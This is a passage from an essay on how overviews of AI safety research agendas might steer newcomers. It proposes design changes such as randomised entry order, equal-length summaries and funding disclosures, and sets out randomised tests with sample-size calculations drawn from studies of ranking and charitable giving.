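The accounts of deference in AI safety also mostly describe people deferring to other people rather than to documents. Newcomers ask experts at workshops what to do, and Carol's friends reassure her that her work is useful. If overviews do cause herding, it is most likely to occur among people who lack those contacts, such as rejected applicants who work alone and learn about the field mainly by reading.

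## What could authors of overviews change, and how would one test it?

An overview's authors decide which entry comes first, how much space each gets, whether to include headcounts and verdicts, and what to tell readers about omissions and funding. Experiments with shoppers, donors and diners suggest that some of these choices affect what people pick. Nobody appears to have published a test of these choices in an AI safety overview, though some tests would need only a few thousand website visits.

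### The order of entries

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) emails economists a weekly list of new papers. It used to list them in the order it had processed them, which was unrelated to their quality. *It's Good to Be First* reports that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the papers at the top, probably because busy readers skim the first few titles and stop. The last paper also got extra attention, according to Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias*.

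The effect of a list's order can look larger than it is when people can influence the order. Physicists post papers on the website arXiv, which announces them each weekday in rough order of submission. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) found that astrophysics papers in first place had a median citation count 83% higher than papers further down. But many authors had raced to submit just after the daily deadline, and their papers tended to attract more citations anyway. Among papers that came first by accident, the advantage was 44%. There were only 147 of these, but papers that landed in the top three places by accident also had a higher median, at 12 citations compared with 9 for papers in positions 10 to 40.

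An overview's author can cause the same confusion by putting the agendas she thinks strongest at the top. If those agendas grow, she can't tell whether their position helped.

Random order solves this problem. The travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order, and *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) analysed about 51,500 of these searches. Moving a hotel from the middle of the list to the top raised its chance of a click by 1.82 percentage points, about 40% of the average click rate of 4.39%. Bookings rose by a similar proportion, 38%. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) used data from the same experiment and found that order affected which hotels people clicked on, but not whether they booked a hotel after clicking. People also clicked less often on a hotel when an advertisement had pushed it down the list. Ursu concluded that position matters because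 looking further takes effort, not because people expect the top hotels to be better.

The hotels people liked most gained the most from a high position. An author with good grounds for preferring some agendas can therefore help readers by putting those first and explaining why. An author without such grounds could have a website shuffle the entries for each visitor. In September 2015, the NBER similarly began to shuffle the entries separately in each of its more than 23,000 weekly emails.

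### Space and the length of the list

Longer entries may attract more support. Hilmy, Lim and Riyanto (2026), in *Screen Set Size and Charitable Giving*, studied an Indonesian website where people who had lost income in the pandemic asked for donations. Every extra 50 words in an appeal was associated with a 0.5-point higher chance of receiving a gift. The site chose at random which appeals each donor saw, but people wrote their own appeals, so the longer ones may have described greater need.

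An author could give every agenda a summary of the same length and put further detail behind a link. Readers would then be less likely to take a long entry as praise. Since summaries of equal length can make weak agendas look stronger than they are, each summary would also need a sentence on the agenda's results so far.

The Indonesian trial also varied how many people donors saw at once. Donors who saw eight made 0.26 more gifts on average than donors who saw ten, while those who saw three made no more gifts than those who saw ten. The share of donors who gave anything did not differ significantly.

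Having a list at all may matter more than its exact length. Schulz, Thiemann and Thöni (*Nudging generosity*, 2018) let people give to any charity they could name, and also showed some of them a list of five well-known charities. The list doubled the amount donated, because more people gave. A review of seventy agendas might get more readers to act if it began with a few suggestions for people with no preference. Those few agendas would probably get most of the benefit, so the author would have to choose them carefully or rotate them.

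### Headcounts or reasons

A newcomer could easily treat the paper counts or names in an overview as votes for an agenda. The website for Arb Research's review shows the number of papers beside each agenda, such as 34 for evaluations of what models can do and 5 for measures of progress towards human-level AI. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) page lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the philosopher David Chalmers among "some names".

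Experiments disagree about how much information about popularity affects people's choices. In *Observational Learning*, Cai, Chen and Fang told some restaurant customers which five dishes were the most popular, and demand for those dishes rose by 13–18%. Naming a few sample dishes had no significant effect, so the customers were responding to other people's choices and not just to the mention. But in *Intuitive Donating*, Horn and Karlan asked shoppers on an auction website for small donations at checkout. Mentioning a charity's popularity didn't increase giving, although describing its mission did.

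A newcomer choosing an agenda is probably more like the diners than the shoppers. She wants to know which option is best, whereas a shopper deciding in a few seconds whether to give a dollar isn't comparing charities. There was also some evidence that popularity influenced people who rarely ate at the restaurant more than it influenced regulars, which suggests that headcounts could affect newcomers more than established researchers.

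The same number of researchers can be stronger evidence of quality for one agenda than for another. Tucker and Zhang (2011), in *How Does Popularity Information Affect Choices?*, studied a directory of wedding businesses that began to show how many clicks each bridal shop had received. Shops in small towns then gained more visits than equally popular shops in large towns, presumably because brides thought a shop must be good to attract so many clicks from so few potential customers. Similarly, 20 researchers on an agenda that requires advanced mathematics may be a better sign of its quality than 20 on an agenda open to any good programmer. An author who prints headcounts could help readers by also stating what skills the work needs and why people joined.

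### Verdicts, critiques and disclosures

A website could go further than Larks's cipher by asking readers to pick three agendas before showing them the author's verdicts, then letting them revise their picks. This would preserve some independent judgement and record how often the verdicts changed people's minds. Readers in a hurry might click through the first step, though.

Critiques would be more useful if each had a sentence stating the main objection. According to *Methodology*, Arb Research looked for critiques through links between forum posts, papers that cited the work, and manual searches, but generally left out criticism on social networks. An entry without critiques would be more informative if it listed where the authors had looked.

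Dating each entry would show readers which claims may be outdated. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. If an agenda grew at that rate, a two-year-old headcount would miss nearly a third of the people now working on it.

If authors explained their omissions, readers wouldn't treat every absence as a rejection. Arb Research lists the subjects it left out, including policy and AI rights. Explaining the omission of particular organisations is harder, because if Zvi marked the charities he hadn't examined, readers could work out which ones he had rejected. He could avoid this by using one label for both rejected charities and those that had asked to be removed, but donors would learn less from it.

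Readers can allow for a funder's interests only if they know who paid. The draft of AISafety.com's *About us* page names the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the site's funder and says the paid staff base decisions solely on what they think will have the most impact. Someone who goes straight to the map won't see this. A note beside any entry for the fund or its grantees would reach more of the people who need this information.

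### Three possible tests

A web directory could show its entries in a different random order to each visitor and record which ones they open. AISafety.com would be a natural place to try this because, according to *Map of AI Safety v2*, the site repeats the entries on its map in a searchable list of cards below. If position mattered as much as it did on Expedia, it would take about 2,400 visits to compare how often visitors open the top entry and one in the middle. At the site's estimated traffic for October 2025, a month would be enough even if only a tenth of visits reached the list.

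The main threat to this test is that extra clicks may not lead to extra applications. Expedia's customers opened only 1.14 hotels per search on average, so getting the first click was a large advantage. A newcomer who looks at 20 programmes before applying may choose the same one whatever the order. To check whether the order affects applications, the directory could add a random code to its links and ask the programmes to record it when someone applies. This would miss people who return later on another device. It would also measure only the effect of position, because every visitor would see the same entries.

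Staggered listing would measure the effect of being included. An author could randomly choose which new agendas to list now and which to list six months later, then compare how applications to each group changed. Thompson and Hanley's Wikipedia trial used much the same method, except that they did not plan to upload the withheld articles later.

The main threat to this trial is other news, such as a large grant or an exciting paper, which could bring in far more applicants than the listing does. Choosing the listed agendas by lot makes such news equally likely in both groups, but it may not balance out when there are few agendas. If the growth in applications typically varied by 50 percentage points between agendas, a trial with 35 agendas in each group could reliably detect an effect of about 33 percentage points. With six in each group, the effect would have to be at least 80 points. Applicants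 who switch from unlisted to listed agendas would also exaggerate the effect, as in any comparison of the two.

The third test is to ask applicants, on application forms, what led them to their topic. MATS already asks about applicants' previous AI safety activities, and its analysis suggested replacing that question with one that captures more depth. A new question could cover where applicants first heard of their topic, why they chose it, and what they would have chosen otherwise.

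The main problem with asking applicants where they first came across an idea is that their answers may be wrong. People forget, and an applicant may prefer to credit a difficult paper instead of a very simplified overview. Programmes could reduce the second problem by asking after they have made their decisions and not showing the answers to mentors. They should also shuffle any list of possible answers, since people may favour those at the top. Even honest answers would not prove that an overview changed an applicant's choices, but they would show which overviews were worth testing.

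### How many people a test would need

Suppose a training programme randomly gives half its applicants an overview that features a small agenda, and wants to know whether more of them choose it. If *p*₁ is the share who choose the agenda without the overview and *p*₂ is the share with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

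The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the overview has no effect. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 2% to 3%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The test would therefore need about 7,600 people in total. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 1,100 per group, so a test on that intake would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise. An 80% chance would require three or four intakes of that size, and more if many people applied repeatedly.

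| Share choosing the agenda or track | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Rises from 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Rises from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| Rises from 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| Rises from 30% to 36% | 960 |

The first row also applies if only half the people who receive the overview read it, because a one-point effect on readers then becomes a half-point effect on the group. The test then needs more than three times as many people as it would if everyone read it.

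One solution is to measure a more common choice. With a single MATS intake, researchers could detect a rise from 30% to 36% in the share of applicants choosing a broad subject such as interpretability. But an overview may have less influence on whether applicants choose a subject that most of them already know.

Pooling small agendas would help more. Suppose 2% of applicants normally choose each of 20 agendas, and a researcher gives each applicant a reading list covering ten of them, chosen at random for that person. If being on the list raises an agenda's share to 3%, 30% of applicants will choose an agenda on their list and 20% will choose one of the other ten. Of those who choose any of the 20, 60% will have picked one from their list, compared with 50% if the lists had no effect. About 400 applicants would be enough to detect this, because each one provides evidence about all 20 agendas.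 If the effect were half as large, the test would need about 1,400 applicants, which is still fewer than apply to one MATS intake.

This design would estimate the average effect of being listed, not the effect on any particular agenda. It would need a group with no reading list to show whether listing some agendas draws people away from the others. An introductory course might be a better setting than a competitive fellowship, because nobody's chance of admission would depend on which list they received.
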